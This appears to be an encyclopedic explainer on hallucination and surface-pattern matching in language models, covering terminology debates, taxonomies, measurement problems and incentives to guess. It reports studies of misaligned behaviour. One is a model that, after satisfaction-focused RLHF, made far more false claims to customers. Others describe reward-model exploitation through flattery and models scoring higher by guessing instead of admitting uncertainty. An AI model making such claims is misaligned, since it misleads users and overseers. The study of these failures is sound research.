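# Hallucination and Surface-Pattern Matching in Large Language Models

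## What do "hallucination" and "surface-pattern matching" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, judge what other people have written. Their output is nearly always fluent, even when it is wrong.

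A *hallucination* is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it should rest on. *Surface-pattern matching* is answering from the wording of a passage, or from a familiar template, when the task depends on what the text means. The two often occur together, but surface-pattern matching can also produce a right answer, because the term refers to how the model arrives at its output, not to a fault in the output as "hallucination" does.

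### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, and a token is a word or a fragment of a word. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the model receives an input, calculates what is most likely to come next and produces an output. To do this, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a very high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the lengthened text. The pick usually involves some chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a high temperature the software picks improbable tokens more often, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

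The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters (internal numbers) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, attributes a model's knowledge of both language and the world to this training. The quality of the text varies. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) puts the training sets of small open models at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens. All of Wikipedia is about 6 billion tokens, so most of the rest has to come from the open web, where nobody can check it piece by piece.

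Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce a second exam question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the later stages that turn this model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, which comes next, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that answers with a high predicted score become more probable, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. A further stage replaces the reward model with a program that checks the outcome, for example whether a mathematical answer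 matches the expected one or code passes its tests. Each stage strengthens whatever scores well, but a score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. *What Broke & Why* warns that padding and flattery can earn undeserved high scores from a reward model, and that a checking program can test the wrong thing.

The finished assistant still produces one token at a time, but in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to blame its errors on that. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their own statistical explanation of why models invent answers does not depend on next-word prediction.

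### Learned knowledge and source text

A model's *learned knowledge* is what it can state from training alone. This knowledge is stored in the parameters, where no one can look it up directly. Brunello notes that the only way to find out what a model has learned is to ask it questions and check the answers by hand. A *source text* is a document or passage that the user, or a search system working for the user, puts in the prompt and that the answer should be based on. The model uses both in the same computation, and an ordinary answer doesn't show which of them a given sentence came from.

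Errors can arise with either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model invented these dates, since the question was clear and there was no source text to misread.

In a contrasting example from Brunello, a user asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and the prompt includes a passage giving its height as 330 metres (1,083 ft). The model answers 1,083 metres. This time the prompt contained the correct height, but the model gave the figure in feet as metres.

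### What counts as each failure

The definition of hallucination uses two standards, the world and the source text, and an answer can meet one but not the other. Classification schemes differ largely in how they divide up these cases. The definition also requires that the content be "presented as fact". If a model answers "I am not sure, but perhaps June", the month may be wrong, but the reader knows the answer is uncertain.

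Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, build their definition around this point and show how rarely researchers have applied it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include many answers that amount to "I don't know".

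Surface-pattern matching relies on *surface cues*, which are features of wording, order, length or format that correlate with the right answer without determining it. People rely on such cues too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" because the question looks familiar, even though they know the ark was Noah's. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, note that language models may make the same mistake.

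Kim and colleagues call this slip a *semantic illusion*, a term borrowed from psychology. To test for it, they take a question that the model has answered wrongly and with confidence, and ask it again, either reworded without adding hints or with a different instruction or temperature. If any version brings out the right answer, they count the error as a semantic illusion, because the knowledge was available and the model failed to apply it. About ten paraphrases are enough to make the labels fairly stable.

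This is similar to surface-pattern matching but not the same. The test shows that the model could produce the right answer, but not that a particular word or template caused the error, since changing the temperature alone can be enough to recover the answer. To attribute an error to a surface cue, an experimenter has to change the cue and observe how the model's answer changes.

### One clinical note, four summaries

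Suppose a doctor's entire note reads, "No history of diabetes; father had diabetes," and a model has to summarise it for a colleague. The note and the four summaries below are invented.

| Summary | Does the note support it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "No personal history of diabetes. Father had diabetes." | Yes | Faithful |
| "No personal history of diabetes. Father had diabetes, diagnosed at 52." | Not the age | Hallucination: an invented detail |
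| "Known diabetic, with a family history of diabetes." | No, the note contradicts it | Hallucination: a word has become a diagnosis |
| "No personal history of diabetes." | Yes | Omission |

The summary with the invented age conveys everything in the note correctly but adds a detail that often appears in notes of this type. Even if the father really was 52, the age would still be a hallucination, because the colleague would assume the doctor had recorded it.

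"Known diabetic" looks like surface-pattern matching. The word "diabetes" occurs twice in a seven-word note, and patients whose notes repeatedly mention diabetes usually have it. The summary fits that pattern but doesn't account for "no" and "father", the words that determine who has diabetes. One bad summary is only weak evidence of its cause, though, because the model could also have written it after randomly sampling a wrong token.

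The fourth summary is true and the note supports it, so it is not a hallucination. It may still do harm because it leaves out a parent's diabetes, which raises the patient's own risk and would matter to a colleague deciding whether to order a blood test. An *omission* is the loss of something from the source text that the reader needed, so identifying one requires knowing what the summary is for.

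A model can also answer a question about the note correctly for a bad reason. Suppose someone asks whether the patient has diabetes, and the model correctly answers "no", but only because the word "no" appears shortly before "diabetes" in the note. The same cue would lead it to answer "no" for a note that says "No change in her diabetes since March", even though that patient is diabetic. A test made up only of notes like the first would not reveal this error, and the model would get a perfect score.

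### The dispute over the word

Brunello traces "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it described output that was fluent in the target language but disconnected from the source sentence. In psychiatry the word has a stricter meaning, a perception-like experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experience and so cannot mistake a false one for a real one. The word also suggests the wrong cause. If the problem were perception, a clean and accurate document in the prompt should fix it, but the "known diabetic" summary was generated from such a document. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a proposal by Mills and Angell to speak of an "AI mirage" instead. That term attributes the illusion to the person, who sees an understanding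 or reliability that is not there, rather than to the machine.

Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false memory that a person produces without meaning to deceive. Patients with dementia or severe memory loss do this, often in convincing detail. The term implies that something plausible has filled a gap, which fits the birthday example well. They concede that the word is less vivid and less widely understood than "hallucination". De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for text, but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition, because transcription programs sometimes insert words that nobody spoke, especially over silence or background noise. They compare language models to patients only in behaviour, since a model has no memory of events to lose. They also exclude cases where a model repeats an error from its training data, because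 the model learned that error rather than inventing it.

"Confabulation" therefore describes only some of the errors, and it does not fit "known diabetic" either, because the note left no gap to fill. Researchers also disagree on what the word means. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that many papers simply use it in place of "hallucination". Even among papers that define it carefully, two definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib, which a model answers correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. For Kim and colleagues, a confabulation is an error that persists across every rephrasing and every setting, so under their definition the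 sotorasib error would be a semantic illusion.

The case for the term "bullshit" starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to truth. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that this describes ChatGPT, which is designed to produce convincing text. In their view, nothing special goes wrong when the output is false, because the same process produces the true sentences. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind. Their argument implies that the bullshit results from the system's purpose, so better inputs would not remove it.

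Their article drew several replies, which *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) reviews and finds incomplete. A shorter piece, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025), makes two objections. The first is that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none. Indifference to truth is not enough, because an actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to its truth, and nobody calls that bullshit. This weakens the hard version more than the soft one, which doesn't require a motive. The second, deeper objection is that a system can track the truth indirectly, and how well it does so depends on its training. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true.

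That last point is open to measurement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared what a model asserts with the probability *p* that it assigns to the statement when the researchers put it as a multiple-choice question. They treat *p* as the model's internal belief and write *y* for the explicit claim, 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

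where *r* is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on *p*, and an index near 1 that they hardly depend on it. (Systematic lying would also give a low index, with a negative *r*, because a liar's claims depend on the truth too.)

Liang and colleagues then simulated a shop in which the model advised customers on products, and varied what the model was told about the feature a customer wanted. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the model had no information on the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before this training and in 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was absent or unsuitable, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The probabilities *p* did not become less accurate to the same extent, so the training's main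 effect was to make the model's claims depend less on *p*.

The model was old and small, and its reward was deliberately short-sighted, so it cannot represent current assistants. Still, before the extra training, its claims matched the information it had fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every language model is inherently indifferent to truth. After the training, they matched it much less. Indifference in this sense seems to be a matter of degree, and feedback can increase it.

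The term "hallucination" will probably remain in use. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) also predicts this and argues for making the term precise. Kim and colleagues keep it as the general name, although they cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Defining hallucination only by the output and what should support it is useful because it leaves the cause open. The father's invented age and the "known diabetic" both count as hallucinations, whether they come from a gap in knowledge, a badly chosen reward or a word that appeared twice.

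## How are hallucinations classified?

Researchers first sorted hallucinations into types while studying automatic summaries, where they could check every statement against the original document. Chat assistants often answer without a source document, so later researchers had to check statements against something else, and they chose different standards. Some kept the old names for their new classes, so "extrinsic hallucination" now has at least three meanings.

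### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The oldest division still in common use comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. They then sorted the marked words into *intrinsic hallucinations*, which misrepresent information from the article, and *extrinsic hallucinations*, which add information that a reader could not infer from it.

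One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London as the Conservative candidate, probably against Labour's Sadiq Khan. One program's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but nothing in the article indicates that he had ever held the office. Another program called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article. A third program correctly added that the election was in 2016, which is also extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues call a correct addition a *factual hallucination* and find it acceptable if it improves the summary.

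In 2023 Ziwei Ji and colleagues published a survey that applied the two classes to text generation in general and reworded their definitions. According to *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, the survey defines intrinsic output as contradicting the source and extrinsic output as impossible to verify from it. Later work often treats these as the original definitions, but they move some errors from one class to the other. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of US president without saying that Obama is the president, and a journalist's summary calls him "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the journalist combined two things from the article. Under Ji's definition it is extrinsic because the article does not contradict it.

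Neither version separates true additions from false ones at the top level. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) makes this distinction by giving each name or other entity in a summary one of four labels: not hallucinated, intrinsic hallucination, factual hallucination or non-factual hallucination. Readers concerned only with false statements can then ignore the correct additions.

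### Factuality and faithfulness

In 2023, Lei Huang and colleagues proposed a different division, for models that answer questions as well as summarise. It separates errors of *factuality*, which is agreement with the world, from errors of *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the source text and the user's instructions. Contradictions within an answer also count as faithfulness errors. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates the scheme's five subtypes with the examples below.

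| Class | Subtype | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | The answer conflicts with a known fact | The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | No real-world evidence can confirm the answer | Sarah Collins was the first person to travel to Mars, in 2022 |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The model does something other than what the user asked | Asked to translate a sentence into Arabic, it writes a different sentence in English |
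| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The answer ignores or alters the supplied text | The text says plastic harms marine life, and the answer says it disrupts recycling in cities |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The reasoning contradicts itself | 5 + 5 × 5 = 50 |

The examples also show that the boundaries are loose. Nobody has travelled to Mars, so the claim about Sarah Collins conflicts with a known fact and could also be classified as a contradiction. The sum is false, but no working is shown, so there is no reasoning that could be self-contradictory. The failed translation may not assert anything false, and it counts as a hallucination only because the scheme includes failures to follow the user's instructions.

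*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still uses these two main classes but divides faithfulness errors by whether the output conflicts with the instructions, a worked example in the prompt, or text the model has already written.

### Which part of the statement is wrong

Finer schemes identify the faulty part of a statement, which helps an editor correct it. In a *wrong-entity* error, the model gives the wrong person, place, date or thing, as when one program changed "Zac Goldsmith" to "Zac Goldwin". The editor can fix this by replacing a word. In a *wrong-relation* error, the names are right but the model connects them wrongly, as in "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" or a summary that called a patient a "known diabetic" when the note recorded diabetes only in the father. A checker can neither confirm nor refute an *unverifiable claim*, such as an age at diagnosis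 that appears in no record, so the editor will usually have to delete it.

A scheme that labels only names and other entities would miss "known diabetic", because the note does mention diabetes. Labelling relations as well catches such errors but makes them harder to count. For example, one program wrote "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". An annotator could count this as three errors (a wrong first name, a wrong party and an election that had not yet happened) or as one hallucinated sentence.

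*HAD* expands Huang's scheme to cover more kinds of text generation. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists factual errors, logical inconsistencies and "temporal disorientation" alongside defamation, financial misinformation and errors in generated code. The list is a useful reminder of what can go wrong, but its categories overlap because they mix kinds of mistake, such as factual errors, with kinds of harm, such as defamation, and kinds of task, such as coding. A false claim that a named person committed fraud last year could fit three of the categories.

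### Training data as the standard

In 2025 researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology changed the meaning of "extrinsic". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, argue that Huang and others had confused hallucination with being wrong. In their view a model hallucinates when its output disagrees with information it had access to, either in the prompt or in its training data. Whether the output agrees with the world is a separate matter. They define the two classes as follows:

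- **Intrinsic hallucination:** output that is not consistent with the input, because it contradicts the input or because the input does not support it.
- **Extrinsic hallucination:** output that is not consistent with the training data, and that the input can neither support nor refute.

Three of the authors, including Ji, had also worked on the 2023 survey whose terms they were redefining.

Their examples show that hallucination and factual error are distinct under these definitions. In late 2024, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another example, a document in the prompt says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris.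 This is the true location, but the answer is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. A model that describes the book collection of a nonexistent Hong Kong shop produces an extrinsic hallucination.

Bang and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, people can disagree about what is true, whereas the training data and the prompt are fixed for any given model. Second, the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing more, while giving it current documents adds knowledge it lacked.

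The definition is hard to apply directly because the training data of most leading models is secret and far too large to search by hand. The tests therefore use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that every leading model has seen it, and also ask about invented things that no training data could describe. Checking an answer against Wikipedia is close to checking whether it is true, so the tests separate hallucination from factual error less cleanly than the definition does. Bang and colleagues also say that output is not hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. A model that repeats a popular myth from the web would then be wrong without hallucinating, but a user who believes the myth is still misinformed.

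The wording is also ambiguous. If a summary adds a detail that the input does not mention, the detail is intrinsic because the input does not support it. It also meets part of the definition of extrinsic, because the input cannot refute it. If the detail is false, it fits both definitions.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, adopt the HalluLens classes and also object to the split between faithfulness and factuality. Suppose a passage in the prompt gives Google's founding year as 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct. Hajji and colleagues argue that the older split would treat this answer as faithful because it is correct, even though it contradicts the passage. They argue that the split confuses the source of an error (such as a failure to follow the input or a gap in the model's knowledge) with the standard used to judge it (such as consistency with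 the input or correctness about the world). The label "factuality hallucination" means that an answer is factually wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model misread a passage or never learned the fact.

The objection is too strong as applied to Huang's scheme, which has a class for context inconsistency and can record the 1998 answer as unfaithful but true. The diagnosis is sounder, because if the passage had said 1998 and the model had answered 2001, the answer would be both unfaithful and false, and neither label would explain its cause. But the HalluLens classes partly share this problem. They are also defined by a standard, either the input or the training data, and someone still has to infer the cause. Hajji and colleagues, for example, count as extrinsic both an invented answer and a failure to recall something the model had presumably learned. The best argument for their classes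 is that, in their experiments on six open models, detectors that compare several sampled answers worked for extrinsic hallucinations and generally failed on intrinsic ones.

The definitions have continued to change from paper to paper. Hajji and colleagues credit the training-data definition to Ji's 2023 survey, although Bang and colleagues present it as their own revision. Cossio defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with "training data or reality", which restores reality as a standard after HalluLens had removed it. Alansari and Luqman start from Ji's definition but illustrate an intrinsic error with a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. Their example includes no source document, so the answer contradicts only real-world fact.

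### Position in embedding space

A more recent approach classifies an answer by measurement, without asking anyone to compare it with the facts. A program called a sentence encoder turns a text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its training places texts with related content close together. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, scales every embedding to the same length, so that all the points lie on a sphere, and measures the distance between two texts as an angle θ. This gives three types:

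- **Type I, unfaithfulness:** the answer lies closer to the question than to the source text it should have used.
- **Type II, confabulation:** the answer lies outside the region where suitable answers to the question lie, as when a model invents an institution or a mechanism.
- **Type III, factual error within the frame:** the answer lies inside that region but is false.

For Type I, Marín divides one angle by the other:

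SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source).

An index value below 1 suggests that the model mostly reworked the question and made little use of the source. In a test on 10,000 examples, the index averaged 1.18 for sound answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. It covers only this kind of unfaithfulness, so it can miss an answer that strays from both the question and the source.

To study the other types, Marín asked a non-expert to answer questions from memory, guessing where necessary. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, this person described a process that corrects protein folding. The answer used vocabulary from another part of biology, so its embedding was farther from that of a correct answer. By contrast, "Sydney" and "Canberra" have similar embeddings as answers to a question about the capital of Australia, because an encoder learns which words occur in similar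 contexts, regardless of which answer is true.

Marín tested this on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, each with a true answer and a false one that reflects a common misconception. Marín's directional measure scored 0.535, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier trained directly on the embeddings reached 0.731, which Marín attributes to style, since the true answers there tend to be longer and more cautious. Marín has not proved that the result holds for every encoder, and the guessed answers all came from one English speaker.

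The types describe how an encoder represents an error and indicate little about how serious it is. A wrong dose in an otherwise normal sentence would be Type III, the hardest to detect, while a harmless invention in strange vocabulary would be Type II. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) proposes a different set of three geometric types, based on the embeddings of single tokens: vague, generic output; confident output from the wrong area of meaning; and output on subjects for which the model has no relevant structure.

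### Two medical schemes

In medicine the consequences of an error matter as much as its form. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. They sort medical hallucinations into seven categories:

1. false or outdated medical facts
2. incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations
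3. faulty chains of medical reasoning
4. neglect, distortion or fabrication of the context in the prompt
5. harmful or unsafe recommendations
6. failure to follow explicit or implicit instructions
7. other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex

This is a very broad use of "hallucination". Neglecting the context can be an omission, and an unsafe recommendation need not contain a false statement. One answer can also fall into several categories, for example if a model invents a citation to support a dangerous dose. This breadth suits a safety audit, because a hospital wants to know about all of these faults, but it means the total measures medical unreliability in general.

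Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, needed a scheme for a different task. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who study the genetic findings in a patient's cancer and recommend treatment. Its reports are highly technical, and the researchers wanted models to rewrite them for patients. They object that earlier schemes, including those of Maynez and colleagues and of Asgari and colleagues, treat anything beyond the source as an error or a hallucination. A patient who reads that a tumour has a certain biomarker needs to know what a biomarker is, and the board's report doesn't explain it because its readers are doctors. A scheme that penalises the explanation would give the best marks to the text that the patient understands least. (Maynez and colleagues do accept true additions, but they still label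 them hallucinations.)

Pakull and colleagues classify every error by type, scope and severity. The type is factual, omission, noise or language. The scope is internal if the error concerns the board's report and external if it concerns general medical knowledge. The severity is minor, major or critical, where a critical error is one that could harm the patient.

| Type | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
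| Factual | Contradicts the report, for example with a wrong diagnosis | Contradicts medical knowledge, for example by misdefining a biomarker |
| Omission | Leaves out a relevant detail about the patient | Leaves out an explanation that a lay reader needs |
| Noise | Repeats unnecessary details from the report | Adds unrelated medical information |

The fourth type is language errors, such as poor grammar or phrasing. This scheme does not count a correct and useful explanation as an error, but it can count the omission of one. Annotators must therefore be experts, because judging an added explanation takes medical knowledge and a view of what the patient needs, whereas checking a summary against its source mostly takes careful reading. The definitions also fit some invented details badly. An age at diagnosis that the report never gave contradicts neither the report nor medical knowledge,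 so it would have to count as noise, which sounds too mild for a false entry about a patient.

Seven oncologists applied the scheme to 50 texts by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. In one case, the board had recommended assessing the patient for a clinical trial, but the model recommended olaparib, a drug that the report did not mention. The drug came from a text about another case, which the researchers had included in the prompt as a style example. Under the oncologists' scheme, this is clearly an error because the text contradicts the report and omits its recommendation. The HalluLens definition is harder to apply because the drug does appear in the input. To judge whether a text is "consistent with the input", someone must first specify which part of the input counts as the source.

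### Five sentences under three schemes

Suppose a model has to summarise a museum leaflet that reads: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1895 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." The leaflet is invented, and one date is wrong: Curie moved to Paris in 1891. The model might write any of the sentences below, which are also invented.

| Sentence | True? | Ji's survey | Huang's survey | Bang and colleagues |
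|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Curie won the physics prize in 1911." | No | Intrinsic | Factual contradiction and context inconsistency | Intrinsic |
| "Curie moved to Paris in 1891." | Yes | Intrinsic | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic |
| "Curie moved to Paris in 1895." | No | No hallucination | Factual contradiction | No hallucination |
| "Curie also won the chemistry prize, in 1911." | Yes | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency if additions count, otherwise none | Intrinsic if additions count, otherwise none |
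| "Curie kept a parrot named Radium." | No evidence | Extrinsic | Factual fabrication | Extrinsic, or intrinsic if additions count |

The schemes agree that the wrong date for the physics prize, the parrot, and the correct date for the move to Paris are all hallucinations. The last one counts even though it is true, because the model replaced what the leaflet says without telling the reader. Someone using the output to check the leaflet for mistakes would miss this one.

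The three schemes disagree about the sentence that repeats the leaflet's mistake. Under Ji's definitions and HalluLens it is not a hallucination, because the model reported its source accurately, while Huang's scheme counts it as a factual error. The mention of the chemistry prize is harder to classify because it is true and almost certainly in the training data, but absent from the leaflet. Under Ji's definition it is extrinsic. In the other two schemes, the classification depends on whether "inconsistent" covers an addition that conflicts with nothing. By the tumour-board reasoning, it would not be an error, provided it helped the reader.

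### Why error rates cannot be compared

Under Ji's definitions, four of these five sentences are hallucinations. Under Huang's, four or five are, and under those in HalluLens, three or four are. Two schemes can both give a rate of 80% but count different sentences. Ji's four, for example, include the chemistry prize but not the repeated mistake.

Real data show the same effect. Maynez and colleagues tested four summarisation programs on 500 articles. Annotators found hallucinations in 73.1% of the summaries by the best program, BERTS2S. The rate falls to 65.3% if true additions are allowed, and to 16.9% if only intrinsic errors count. Under the broadest definition, summaries by BBC journalists had a higher rate than the program's, at 76.9%. These summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, so even good journalism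 can have a high hallucination rate under this definition.

The unit of counting also matters. PTGEN, a program that can copy words from the article, had extrinsic hallucinations in 63.3% of its summaries, slightly less than BERTS2S's 64.1%. But its extrinsic hallucinations contained more words in total, 12,075 against 9,302. In the tumour-board study, 16% of paragraphs contained an error, and a typical document had two errors.

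Modern tests differ even more in what they count. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used four tasks in a single study:

- In RAGTruth, a response fails if it contains at least one passage that the supplied text does not support, even if the passage is true.
- In PreciseWikiQA, a response fails if the short answer is wrong. The researchers leave out questions that the model declined to answer.
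- In NonExistentRefusal, a response fails if the model accepts that an invented thing exists, however many or few details it makes up.
- In LongWiki, a response fails if its score for a long answer falls below 0.5.

The LongWiki score combines precision *P*, the share of the model's claims that Wikipedia supports, with recall *R*, the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

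If a model makes eight claims and all of them are right, then *P* = 1 and *R* = 8/32 = 0.25, so the answer scores 0.4 and fails even though it contains no unsupported claim. A model can lower its error rate on PreciseWikiQA by declining the hardest questions. Averaging the four rates, or comparing one model's rate on RAGTruth with another's on PreciseWikiQA, would not help a buyer.

The choice of questions has just as strong an effect. Pan and colleagues measured hallucination with 131 medical questions, chosen because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated on them. On average, nine proprietary models, mostly from 2025, hallucinated on 62.6% of the questions, and six open models on 72.5%. (The paper's summary gives over 74%, which is higher than either average.) These rates help compare the 15 models, but they don't estimate how often a patient with an ordinary question gets a false answer.

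Mixing types of hallucination can also change which detection method scores higher. Marín compared the directional measure with a program that judges entailment, meaning whether the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the directional measure scored 0.243 higher on a collection of expert-identified errors and 0.131 lower on a collection of short biographies. Marín's explanation is that the biography collection puts invented content and small factual slips under one label, and the directional measure can find only the invented content.

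People applying the same scheme do not always agree either. Maynez and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.73 for sorting words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for deciding whether a hallucinated summary was true. The annotators thus agreed more on the facts, which they could check with Wikipedia and a search engine, than on what an article supports. *FEQA* (2020), another study of news summaries, reports that agreement on faithfulness was lower when the summary heavily reworded the article than when it mostly copied it.

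The oncologists in the tumour-board study agreed with each other at 0.72 on whether an error was present and 0.94 on critical errors. These figures are Gwet's AC1, which suits data in which errors are rare, and they aren't comparable with the kappas. Most paragraphs had no critical error, and two doctors who both mark nothing count as agreeing, so the 0.94 doesn't mean that they would nearly always identify the same critical errors.

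Pan and colleagues used a program built from language models for the classification. Its agreement with physicians' labels, measured by a related kappa statistic, was 0.638 when it ran on OpenAI's models and 0.369 when it ran on Anthropic's. A different program would probably have produced a different hallucination rate, even with the same seven categories, questions and answers.

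## Why do models invent an answer instead of saying they do not know?

DeepSeek-V3 invented dates for Adam Kalai's birthday when it could have declined to answer. The best-developed explanation of why models guess in such cases comes from Kalai's own group, which released it in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The group argues that pretraining produces a model that guesses at facts it cannot have learned, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Later training could stop this, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model can score higher by guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, so they are partly describing their own employer's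 practice.

### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues start their argument with a task that seems easier than writing: sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can do it, because it assigns a probability to every text, and we can count a text as valid if its probability exceeds a cut-off. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly.

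Their proof uses a finite set of plausible texts, which consists of valid texts *V* and errors *E*. The numbers of texts in each are |*V*| and |*E*|. The training text follows a probability distribution *p* that contains no errors, and the model has learned its own distribution *q*. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that *q* gives to the texts in *E*. In the sorting test, half of the texts come from *p* and the other half are random picks from *E*. The model accepts a text as valid if *q* gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and err_iiv is the share of the test that it sorts wrongly. The bound is then

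err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term is δ = |*q*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *T* is the set of texts the model accepts. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to those texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each mistake counts in the two tasks. If the model accepts an error, it generates that text with probability above 1/|*E*|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the sorting test. If the model rejects valid texts, it has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The total probability it gives to rejected texts must match their total in the training distribution to within δ. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total, so errors make up the rest.

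Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and, for now, must answer with a date. One date is correct and the other 364 are errors. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date exceeds the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

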